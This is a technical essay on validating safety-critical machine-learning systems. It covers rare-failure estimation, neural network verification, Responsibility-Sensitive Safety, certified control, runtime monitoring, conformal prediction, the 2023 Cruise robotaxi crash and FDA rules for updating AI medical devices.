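### Estimating a rare probability

Measuring a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million random runs, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARCE*. The number of failures in a random sample typically varies by about its own square root. A tester who expects 100 failures will usually see between 90 and 110, which is an error of 10%, and expecting 100 failures takes 10 million runs. For a failure probability *p* and *n* runs, the relative error is about

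$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If *p(x)* is the probability of scenario *x* in real use, *q(x)* is its probability in the test, and *F(x)* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *n* runs is

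$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

The fraction is the importance weight. Suppose 1% of drives take place in heavy fog, and a car crashes in one foggy drive in 1,000 but never in clear weather. Its overall crash rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester makes half of the simulated drives foggy, so each foggy drive gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. In 10,000 drives the tester can expect five crashes, which count as 0.1 of a crash after weighting. That is 0.1 in 10,000, the same 1 in 100,000 as the true rate. Estimating the rate with an error of 10% takes 200,000 drives this way instead of 10 million.

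*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to the traffic around a driverless car. Most of the time, the simulated cars behaved like human drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous move. The weight of a drive is the product of the weights of its manoeuvres. To train the network, the researchers discarded the time steps in which nothing dangerous could happen, which were more than 99% of the total.

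On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about one in 6 million 400-metre drives in normal traffic, and about one in 310 among the trained cars. After weighting, each crash among the trained cars counted on average as a twenty-thousandth of a crash. Estimating the crash rate in normal traffic to within 30% took 91,000 drives among the trained cars, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track with normal traffic.

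They mainly varied the other vehicles and the road layout, and left weather, signs and temporary changes such as road works for later. An estimate like theirs therefore couldn't have included the closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's recalls.

### When the tests miss a kind of failure

Suppose the car in the fog example also crashes in one clear drive in 50,000, because a low sun blinds its camera. Its true crash rate is then about 3 in 100,000. The tester still runs 5,000 foggy and 5,000 clear drives. There is a 90% chance that none of the clear drives crashes, and the tester then reports roughly 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate. The other 10% of the time, at least one clear drive crashes, with a weight of 1.98, and the estimate is seven times the true rate or more. The estimate is right on average, but a tester who runs the test once will probably get a number that is much too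 low. They couldn't tell this from the results, because the foggy crashes agree well with one another.

If the tester runs no clear drives, even the average is wrong, because the calculation works only if every scenario that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

Feng and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. In one variant of the training, the simulated traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, yet the finished tests underestimated the car's crash rate. They could tell because they had also run about 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. Developers use importance sampling when such a check is impractical, so they should not take a rising number of crashes as a sign that the estimate is improving.

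A partial remedy is to keep drawing some tests from ordinary conditions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, take a share α of the tests from the region where they expect failures and the rest from normal use. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which lets them calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from a limited number of runs. With confidence 1 − β,

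$$P_{fail} \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Here *Z̄* is the weighted estimate, *V̂* is the sample variance of the weighted results, and *N* is the number of runs. The last term allows for failures that haven't appeared in the tests. The 10,000 drives in the fog example are a mixture of this kind, with α just under one half. If they produce the expected five crashes in fog and none in clear weather, the estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the bound at 95% confidence is about 1 in 580. The estimate's apparent precision is misleading. The bound is valid, but it is nearly 60 times the true rate.

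Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to stay within a band of heights. The learned failure region missed some of the failures, but the bound still held because 85% of the flights came from ordinary conditions. With a million flights, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain random testing and a true rate of about 1.37%. This is a modest gain, and the test did not involve rare failures, since the failure rate was above 1%. If every test passes, their bound is looser than the one from plain random testing. At 95% confidence and the same α, it is about 10/*N*, compared with 3/*N*.

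### Five steps of one in ten

Subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for more than two decades, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The engineer defines nested events, each containing the next, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_2)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

For a car and a pedestrian, the events could be gaps of less than 10 metres, then 6, then 3, and so on down to a collision. The tester runs 20,000 random scenarios and keeps the tenth with the smallest gaps. The tester then varies these slightly to make 20,000 new scenarios, discarding any variation whose gap is larger than the largest one kept. Again, the tester keeps the tenth with the smallest gaps. If a collision is five such steps away, its probability is (1/10)^5, or 1 in 100,000. The procedure takes about 100,000 runs instead of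 10 million.

The score that ranks the scenarios, here the gap, has to lead toward every kind of failure. If the car usually comes close to pedestrians at night, the first cut may leave only night scenarios. The count then misses a rare daytime failure in which the car gives no sign of trouble until it hits someone. Choosing a good score is even harder for an image classifier, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an image is to being misclassified.

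Wang and colleagues therefore learn the score from data. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. They tested the method, SCARCE, on a classifier of handwritten digits, using 100 images with random disturbances. They ran a million random trials per image to establish the true failure probability, which averaged 0.403%. SCARCE's estimates averaged between 0.402% and 0.403%, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.964%.

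The test shows that a badly chosen score can more than double the estimate. The test is less informative about very rare failures, since the average failure rate was about 1 in 250. SCARCE also needs examples of failures to learn what is close to a failure, and a kind of failure missing from the examples may get a low score.

SCARCE guarantees that, under its assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that its estimate is 20 or more times the true probability. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would then suggest that the true probability is at least about 1 in 2 million. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the true probability could be above the estimate, which is what a safety engineer needs to know.

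Research on language models has a similar gap. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far add up to a lower bound on the total. This bound is certain if the program that labels answers as harmful is right. The upper bound still comes from random sampling, and neither bound applies to other prompts.

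### Small changes to an image

Proofs about trained networks mostly concern small changes to one input. Image classifiers can change their answer after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. For example, suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds the results, and decides by the total. Shifting every pixel value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, raises the total by about 5.9 if each shift is in the direction that increases it. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.015. Random noise can therefore leave a classifier's answers unchanged even if a deliberate change of the same size would flip them.

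A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the answer. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and a network that gives each class *k* a score *f_k*, it establishes that

$$f_y(x') > f_k(x') \quad \text{for all } k \ne y \text{ and all } x' \text{ with } \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon$$

The number ε is the most that any pixel value may change. There are far too many altered images to test each one, so a verifier works with ranges. It starts with the range of each pixel, calculates the range of every neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the proof is complete.

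Ranges calculated this way are usually too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the problem at 0.5 and handling each half separately narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. Modern verifiers track some relations between neurons and split the problem where necessary. The number of cases can double with each split, so many attempts run out of time.

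### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition in neural network verification gives a good idea of the current scale. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and there were 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

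The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters. It classifies photographs, and the problems involved changing anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The best-known safety problem uses small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Two image-classifying transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 parameters each, and their developers had cut them to two or three layers so that verifiers could handle them. The object detector was a reduced version of a well-known one and took images of 52 by 52 pixels.

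Judging verifiers by parameter counts alone overestimates what they can do. One team trained image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran a leading verifier on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each image.

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
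| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A wider version of the first network classified more images correctly (85.4%) but had fewer certificates (60.3%), and the share of attempts that timed out rose from 7% to 14%. Certified networks also lose a lot of accuracy, and a detector that is right 57% of the time would be useless in a car no matter how stable its answers were.

A certificate covers only small changes to an image the developer already has, not a new image or a larger change such as a different coat or a wet lens. One set of problems permits camera movement, which is closer to what happens in a vehicle, but the limit for forward movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Uesato and colleagues noted that by 2018 many papers had questioned the practical value of certificates for small pixel changes. These certificates are still useful against an attacker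 who can alter an image only slightly, and as evidence that ordinary sensor noise won't change a particular answer.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition organizers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one, and they include some problems with hidden failures to catch tools that wrongly report there are none. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs with rounded ones. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the second-place tool over two months. A safety argument that relies on a certificate needs evidence about the verifier as well as the network.

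### Changing conditions and moving cars

Certificates for single images don't address dataset shift, where the mix of cases changes. A *distributionally robust* bound limits the failure rate under every distribution within some distance of the tested one. If *P* is the tested distribution, *D* measures how far another distribution *Q* is from it, and δ is the permitted distance, the developer has to show that

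$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\delta} P_Q(\text{failure}) \le AC$$

with *AC* as the acceptance criterion. How useful this is depends on the choice of *D*. Suppose a system fails in 1 case in 10,000 under *P*. If no kind of case becomes more than three times as common, the failure rate can't exceed 3 in 10,000. But if the developer knows only that up to 1% of cases may be replaced by arbitrary others, all of those might be failures, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. In both cases the mathematics is simple, and the hard part is justifying the limit on how much the world will change. Before the pandemic, few hospitals would have chosen a limit wide enough for COVID-19.

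A proof about one output also doesn't cover what happens next. If a network steers a car slightly too far left, the camera's view changes, and the next output depends on the new view. *Closed-loop verification* covers the network and the vehicle together. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates every steering command the network could give and every position the car could then reach, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of the sets contains a collision, the car is safe for that long. Any overestimate in these sets builds up from step to step, so proofs over long periods are difficult.

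Some problems in the 2026 competition avoid the repetition by requiring a proof about only one step. The developer trains a network to mark a set of states as safe, and the verifier proves that, from any state in the set, the controller keeps the system in the set for the next step. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it. These problems describe the system with two to six numbers, such as position and speed, and use networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

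Proving the absence of failures is much harder when the system uses a camera, because the proof needs a mathematical description of the camera's image from each position. In a problem about taxiing aircraft, the developers used a second network to generate the image of the taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof therefore covers only images that this network can produce, and would not cover puddles if the network never generates a taxiway with one.

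### A safe following distance

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by proving properties of the driving rules instead of the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, took this approach in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

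For the rule about not hitting anyone from behind, they assume the worst reasonable case. The car ahead brakes as hard as *a_max,brake*. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating at *a_max,accel*, and then brakes at no less than *a_min,brake*. With speeds *v_r* for the rear car and *v_f* for the front one, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{max,accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{max,accel})^2}{2a_{min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max,brake}}\right\}$$

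The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at up to 8. The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is about 40 metres.

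The proof extends this to a journey of any length. A car may drive in any way while the gap is safe. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car must brake after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it can't reach the car ahead in the meantime. When the gap is safe again, the same argument applies again.

The guarantee can fail if the numbers assumed in it are wrong. If the car ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, a rear car that kept the 40-metre gap hits it at about 14 mph. If the road is wet and the rear car itself manages only 3 instead of 4, it hits the car ahead at about 23 mph. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a similar mistake. They calculated the safe starting positions for a car with cruise control, assuming it could brake at 8 metres per second squared. When they let it brake at only 3, it crashed from 0.845%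 of the positions.

Assuming that other cars may brake harder makes the guarantee stronger but the driving slower. If the car ahead might stop instantly, the gap in the example grows from 40 to 65 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, because the values determine what behaviour a driver may expect from others. This seems right, since a manufacturer that chose its own values would have a commercial reason to assume gentle braking.

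RSS is meant to ensure that a car doesn't cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. A car boxed in on a highway, for example, can't stop others from hitting it. In most of the recent injury and airbag crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo. Perfect compliance by the Waymo with the following-distance rule would have prevented few of them.

More importantly, the formula works only if the car measures the gap and speeds correctly. A car that doesn't detect the vehicle ahead calculates no gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose using at least two independent systems to detect any object. Their target is one death in a billion hours of driving. If each system made a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and each could be tested with only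 about 95,000 failure-free hours. But this again assumes that the errors are independent. If just 1% of one system's errors also affect the other, both fail together about once in 3 million hours.

### A small checker for a large network

Proving that the sensing is correct would be better, but a verifier can't check "every pedestrian is detected" without a rule that decides whether any given image contains a pedestrian. Developers train networks because they have no such rule, which is also why robustness certificates start from an image a person has already labelled.

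Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, reply that nobody has to verify the learned part if a much simpler component can check its conclusions. They begin with an ordinary monitor that reads a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, and brakes if too many beams come back from nearby. In heavy snow it will brake constantly. If the engineers raise the limit to tolerate snow, it may miss a motorcycle, which blocks few beams. If they add software that tells snowflakes from obstacles, the monitor becomes too complicated to verify.

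In certified control, the main system does the difficult interpretation and then has to submit evidence to a monitor. To keep driving, it selects lidar readings that show an empty lane and leaves out those it classifies as snow. The sensor signs each reading, so the main system can't fabricate any. The monitor checks that every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings reach the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If so, any object taller and wider than those gaps must be farther away than the stopping distance. If the main system misclassifies a real obstacle as snow, the omitted readings leave a large gap, and the monitor does not let the car continue.

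Jackson and colleagues built this on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the monitor let it drive on. They then altered the main system to ignore plastic cables representing fallen branches, and the monitor stopped the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 in the main system and its libraries, and they proved by hand that it works as specified. They also used software to verify, for up to 100 readings, that evidence the monitor accepts rules out an obstacle of the stated size.

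The proof doesn't show that the monitor detects every pedestrian. A tall but very thin object can stand between the lidar readings and be missed. The monitor also can't tell a paper bag from a rock, so it will stop for both. The proof assumes that the lidar and brakes work and that the assumed stopping distance is right. Above all, the monitor checks only whether the lane is empty now, so it won't stop for a person who is about to step into it. In Tempe, the software placed the woman partly in the car's lane only 1.5 seconds before the impact.

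The approach gives engineers a precise statement they can verify without defining a pedestrian, because a car should not drive into any solid object of that size. It suits collision avoidance better than medicine, because a short program can check physical evidence that a lane is empty, but no comparably simple test shows that an X-ray contains no tumour.

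## Detecting failures in operation

Since no short program can check a diagnosis, developers have to estimate how likely the model is to be right about each patient, so that the system can withhold doubtful outputs. Saria and Subbaswamy call this task "assessing pointwise reliability" and recommend two tests. A case passes the *density* test if the training data contain cases close to it. It passes the *local-fit* test if the model was accurate on the training cases closest to it.

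### Close to the data, or accurate nearby

Suppose a pneumonia model receives an X-ray of a 75-year-old with heart failure. The training data include 400 similar X-rays, so the case passes the density test. But the model got 120 of the 400 wrong, because fluid from heart failure can look like pneumonia, so the case fails the local-fit test. Now suppose the X-ray is of a four-year-old, and nearly all the training data come from adults. The closest matches are small adults, and the model was right about every one of them. The child's X-ray passes the local-fit test but fails the density test, because the matches are too different for the model's success on them to be good evidence that it will be right about the child.

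*Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts*, a 2024 weather study, is a rare trial of both tests outside the laboratory. It measured local fit by the model's average error on three nearby training cases. Forecasts that failed had typical errors 60% to 150% above the average.

Both tests depend on what counts as close. Two X-rays of the same chest can differ in almost every pixel if the patient moved slightly, while a small tumour changes very few pixels. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, therefore measure closeness through the model itself. Their method estimates how much a prediction would change if the developer had trained the model on slightly different data. It draws a new sample from the training examples, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Instead of retraining the model on this sample, it calculates approximately how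 the parameters would shift, makes the prediction again, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the predictions is the uncertainty score σ. With many training examples,

$$\sigma^2(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2\, k(x, x_i)$$

Here *r_i* is the model's error on training example *i*, and *k* is large when a parameter change that alters the prediction for *x_i* also alters the prediction for *x*. Large errors on similar examples therefore raise the score, as the local-fit test requires. The score also accounts for density, because it rises where the training data only weakly determine the parameters that matter for *x*. In Schulam and Saria's experiments, the score identified inaccurate predictions better than existing tools for checking trained models.

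The formula can fail for very large networks because they can fit their training examples almost perfectly. Every *r_i* is then close to zero, and so is the score, even for patients the model will get wrong. Developers can avoid this in the simple local-fit test by using examples held out of training.

Neither test detects the error when a new case looks ordinary but the features the model relies on no longer predict the same outcome. For example, the model that relies on the portable scanner's label misdiagnoses a healthy patient's portable X-ray. The X-ray still passes both tests because it closely resembles many training X-rays, most of which the model classified correctly.

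### Declining to answer

A system with a *reject option* gives no output when a case looks too doubtful. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it does answer. Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays, and its chance of being wrong is 1% for 600 of them, 6% for 250, 20% for 100 and 40% for the last 50. If the system rejects the most doubtful X-rays first, it faces this choice:

| X-rays answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among answers |
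|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 61 | 6.1% |
| 950 | 95% | 41 | 4.3% |
| 850 | 85% | 21 | 2.5% |
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

Where the system should stop answering depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong answer. If sending an X-ray to a radiologist is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%, which means answering 850. This rule works only if the estimated chance of error matches the actual error rate. Schulam and Saria cite research showing that the confidence scores of large networks are often inaccurate unless developers correct them.

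The error rate on the X-rays the model answers also makes the system look better than it is. The 150 rejected X-rays are the hard ones, and the radiologist may miss the same cases as the model. If the radiologist misreads 15% of them, the hospital makes about 44 errors in total instead of 61, but if the radiologist misreads 27%, rejecting them does not reduce the total.

### Conformal prediction with 1,000 patients

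Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers, and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. For an error level of 5%, the procedure is:

1. The developer sets aside 1,000 calibration patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom appeared in the training data.
2. For each patient, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. A high score means the model did badly.
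3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 951st as the threshold. The rank is 1,001 × 0.95, rounded up. Suppose the threshold is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient a 70% chance of pneumonia, 22% of heart failure and 8% of neither, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

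The proof only requires counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The list contains the true diagnosis whenever this score is among the lowest 951, so

$$P(\text{list contains the true diagnosis}) \ge \frac{951}{1001} \approx 95\%$$

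The argument holds for any model, however bad. A bad model just produces long lists.

The 5% is an average over possible groups of calibration patients. With any one group of 1,000, the true error rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. The 5% is also an average over all lists, which matters if a hospital acts on single-diagnosis lists and sends the longer ones to a doctor. If 800 of the next 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis and the longer lists always contain the right one, all 50 errors fall among those 800, and the error rate in the cases nobody checks is 6.25%.

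The error rate for a small group of patients can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 patients are adults, with an error rate of 2%, and 100 are children, with an error rate of 32%. That makes 18 errors among the adults and 32 among the children. The overall rate is the promised 5%, but the children account for nearly two-thirds of the errors while making up a tenth of the patients.

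The developer can calibrate separately for children. With 100 calibration children, the threshold becomes the 96th-lowest score among them, and the guarantee then applies to children as a group. Their lists will be longer, but the doctor can at least see from this that the model can't narrow down the diagnosis. Separate calibration only protects groups that the developer identifies beforehand and can find enough patients for.

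Dataset shift breaks the guarantee because the new patient does not come from the calibration population. If the hospital opens a children's clinic and children become half of its patients, the single threshold gives an error rate of 17%. A developer who knows the new mix can correct for it by giving more weight to the children in the calibration data. This correction doesn't work if the link between the image and the disease has changed, as it has for the portable-scanner model. The system keeps producing lists of the usual length, and nothing in them shows that the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

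### An unfamiliar input or a wrong output

Many runtime monitors detect inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* inputs. Detecting these inputs is not the same as detecting wrong outputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays come from a new scanner, and the model misclassifies 5 of them and 45 of the other 950. A monitor that rejects every X-ray from the new scanner and no others would discard 45 correct answers and catch only 5 of the 50 errors. The error rate among the remaining answers would drop from 5% to 4.7%.

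Real monitors are far from perfect even at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs, which it could only misclassify. A standard detector, which measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images, separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from trucks, many of which dogs share, but its training had not required it to learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

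Other detectors use the model's uncertainty about which label to choose. Li and colleagues point out that a model that has never seen dogs can be confident about one because it looks like a cat, and unsure about a familiar kind of image that is ambiguous. They also trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor could do. On the harder image sets, even this classifier couldn't cleanly separate the two using the network's internal representations. Better ways of measuring distance therefore can't fully solve the problem, because the representations lack some of the necessary information.

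Detecting wrong outputs matters more for safety than detecting unfamiliar inputs. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), several studies have found that techniques tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs are generally worse at detecting wrong outputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that evaluations mostly treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a system in use receives both.

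A monitor's performance also depends on how developers trained the model it monitors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76%, more accurate versions tended to be easier to monitor (a correlation of 0.38). Above 76%, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The average decline was tiny, but some detectors got much worse and others did not get worse at all. A developer who retrains a model to make it more accurate therefore has to retest the monitor.

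### What a rejection leads to

Rejecting a case makes a system safer only if what happens next is safer than using the output would have been. If a model rejects an X-ray, the image can usually wait for a radiologist. If a sepsis model rejects a case and displays nothing, the effect is the same as reporting that the patient is fine. A car at speed needs an automatic fallback, such as braking or pulling over, because there is no time to wait for a person to respond.

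On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Its analysis is part of the report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. The car's software chose its response to a collision based on how severe it seemed. A frontal impact with a person would have led to an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the lidar sensors used by the collision detector could pick up only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and chose to stop in the outermost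 lane instead. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled edge in its map made its position unacceptable, so it drove on.

The robotaxi was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that remote staff connected to it within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them. It ended the manoeuvre because her body was making a wheel slip, which it treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

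Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even by reacting to the other driver's collision. Koopman, using figures from Exponent's own report, says that braking when the woman entered the lane would have avoided the impact. She was then 21.5 feet ahead of the car, which was going 18.4 mph. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 14 feet to stop, leaving a little over a quarter of a second for the software and brakes to respond. Avoiding the impact this way was therefore physically possible but difficult. The dragging was much easier to prevent, because the car only had to stay where it was. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

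The industry calls the state that a fallback is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term requires only a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over usually reduces risk, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash, as the Waymo stranded near the Golden Gate Bridge did. But with a person under the car, pulling over was more dangerous than staying still. Engineers therefore have to analyse a fallback like any other control action, including when it would be unsafe. Koopman suggests that after a likely collision with a pedestrian, the car should at least need permission from remote staff before moving again.

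The fallback also shared a cause with the original failure. The software had lost track of the woman before the impact, and it used the same tracking to decide what it had hit. A more independent fallback would use a simpler rule, such as treating any unexplained impact as an impact with a person.

Someone also has to report what the monitors and staff detect. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. In those meetings Cruise tried to play a video of the whole crash but didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept three of its audiences from seeing the video clearly. The investigators found no proof of intentional deception. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the meetings.

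### Waiting for the outcomes

A monitor that judges one case at a time can miss a gradual decline, so developers also need to track the model's performance over months. They can measure its error rate, but true outcomes often arrive late. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 women a month, of whom 12 have breast cancer, and its model normally misses two. After the clinic replaces its scanners, the model misses four a month, and these missed cancers are discovered a year later. One month of results is weak evidence, because at the old rate chance alone would produce four or more misses about one month in seven. Three months of doubled misses would be convincing evidence of a decline, but by then 15 months have passed since the scanners were replaced, and the model has missed about 30 extra cancers.

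Developers can monitor the model's inputs immediately, such as patients' ages or the brightness of the images. This detects changes in the mix of cases, which *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls covariate shift. It can't reliably detect concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. It also raises false alarms, since a model may work well on older patients or brighter images. Tracking how many patients the model flags has the same limits. A better early check is for radiologists to reread a random sample of X-rays each month, including some that the model marked as clear. This takes radiologists' time, but it gives the clinic an estimate of the error rate within weeks.

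Treatment also changes the outcomes used to judge a model. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent half of these cases. The records then show 20 cases of sepsis, so the model's alerts appear to be 20% correct when 40% were correct. More effective treatment would lower the apparent figure further. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk without treatment for the patients whom the alerts help most.

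Recording who received treatment, and when, helps analysts estimate what would have happened without it, but sicker patients tend to get treated sooner, so the estimate depends on assumptions. Hiding a random share of the alerts, as the MetroHealth trial did, gives an estimate that relies less on those assumptions. Hiding alerts is defensible while nobody knows whether they help, but hard to justify once that is known.

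### Changing a device after approval

The natural remedy for a model that has deteriorated is an update, but an update makes much of the earlier evidence out of date. Conformal thresholds and lists of similar cases that the model got right both need recalculating, the thresholds because the new version gives different probabilities. The new version can also be better on average but worse for some patients. If it corrects 30 errors and introduces 10, the average improves, but the model is now wrong on 10 kinds of case where doctors had learned to trust it.

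The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers arrange some updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's current final guidance, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each one. For example, a maker might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners, on condition that it still finds at least 90% of pneumonias in adults and in children.

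This is a sensible answer to slow updates, like the one that left hospitals using Epic's first sepsis model. But the FDA then approves a procedure for producing new versions without reviewing each one, so the validation method has to be strict. Suppose a version that is worse than the current one has a 5% chance of passing the planned test by luck. If a company tries 20 such versions, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time. A plan also covers only changes that the maker foresaw, and a new disease or a change in how doctors work may require an update that the maker did not foresee.

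The rules for the rest of a device's life are less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had not yet finalized the guidance but had made doing so a priority for the following twelve months. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market.

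### Recalls and adverse events

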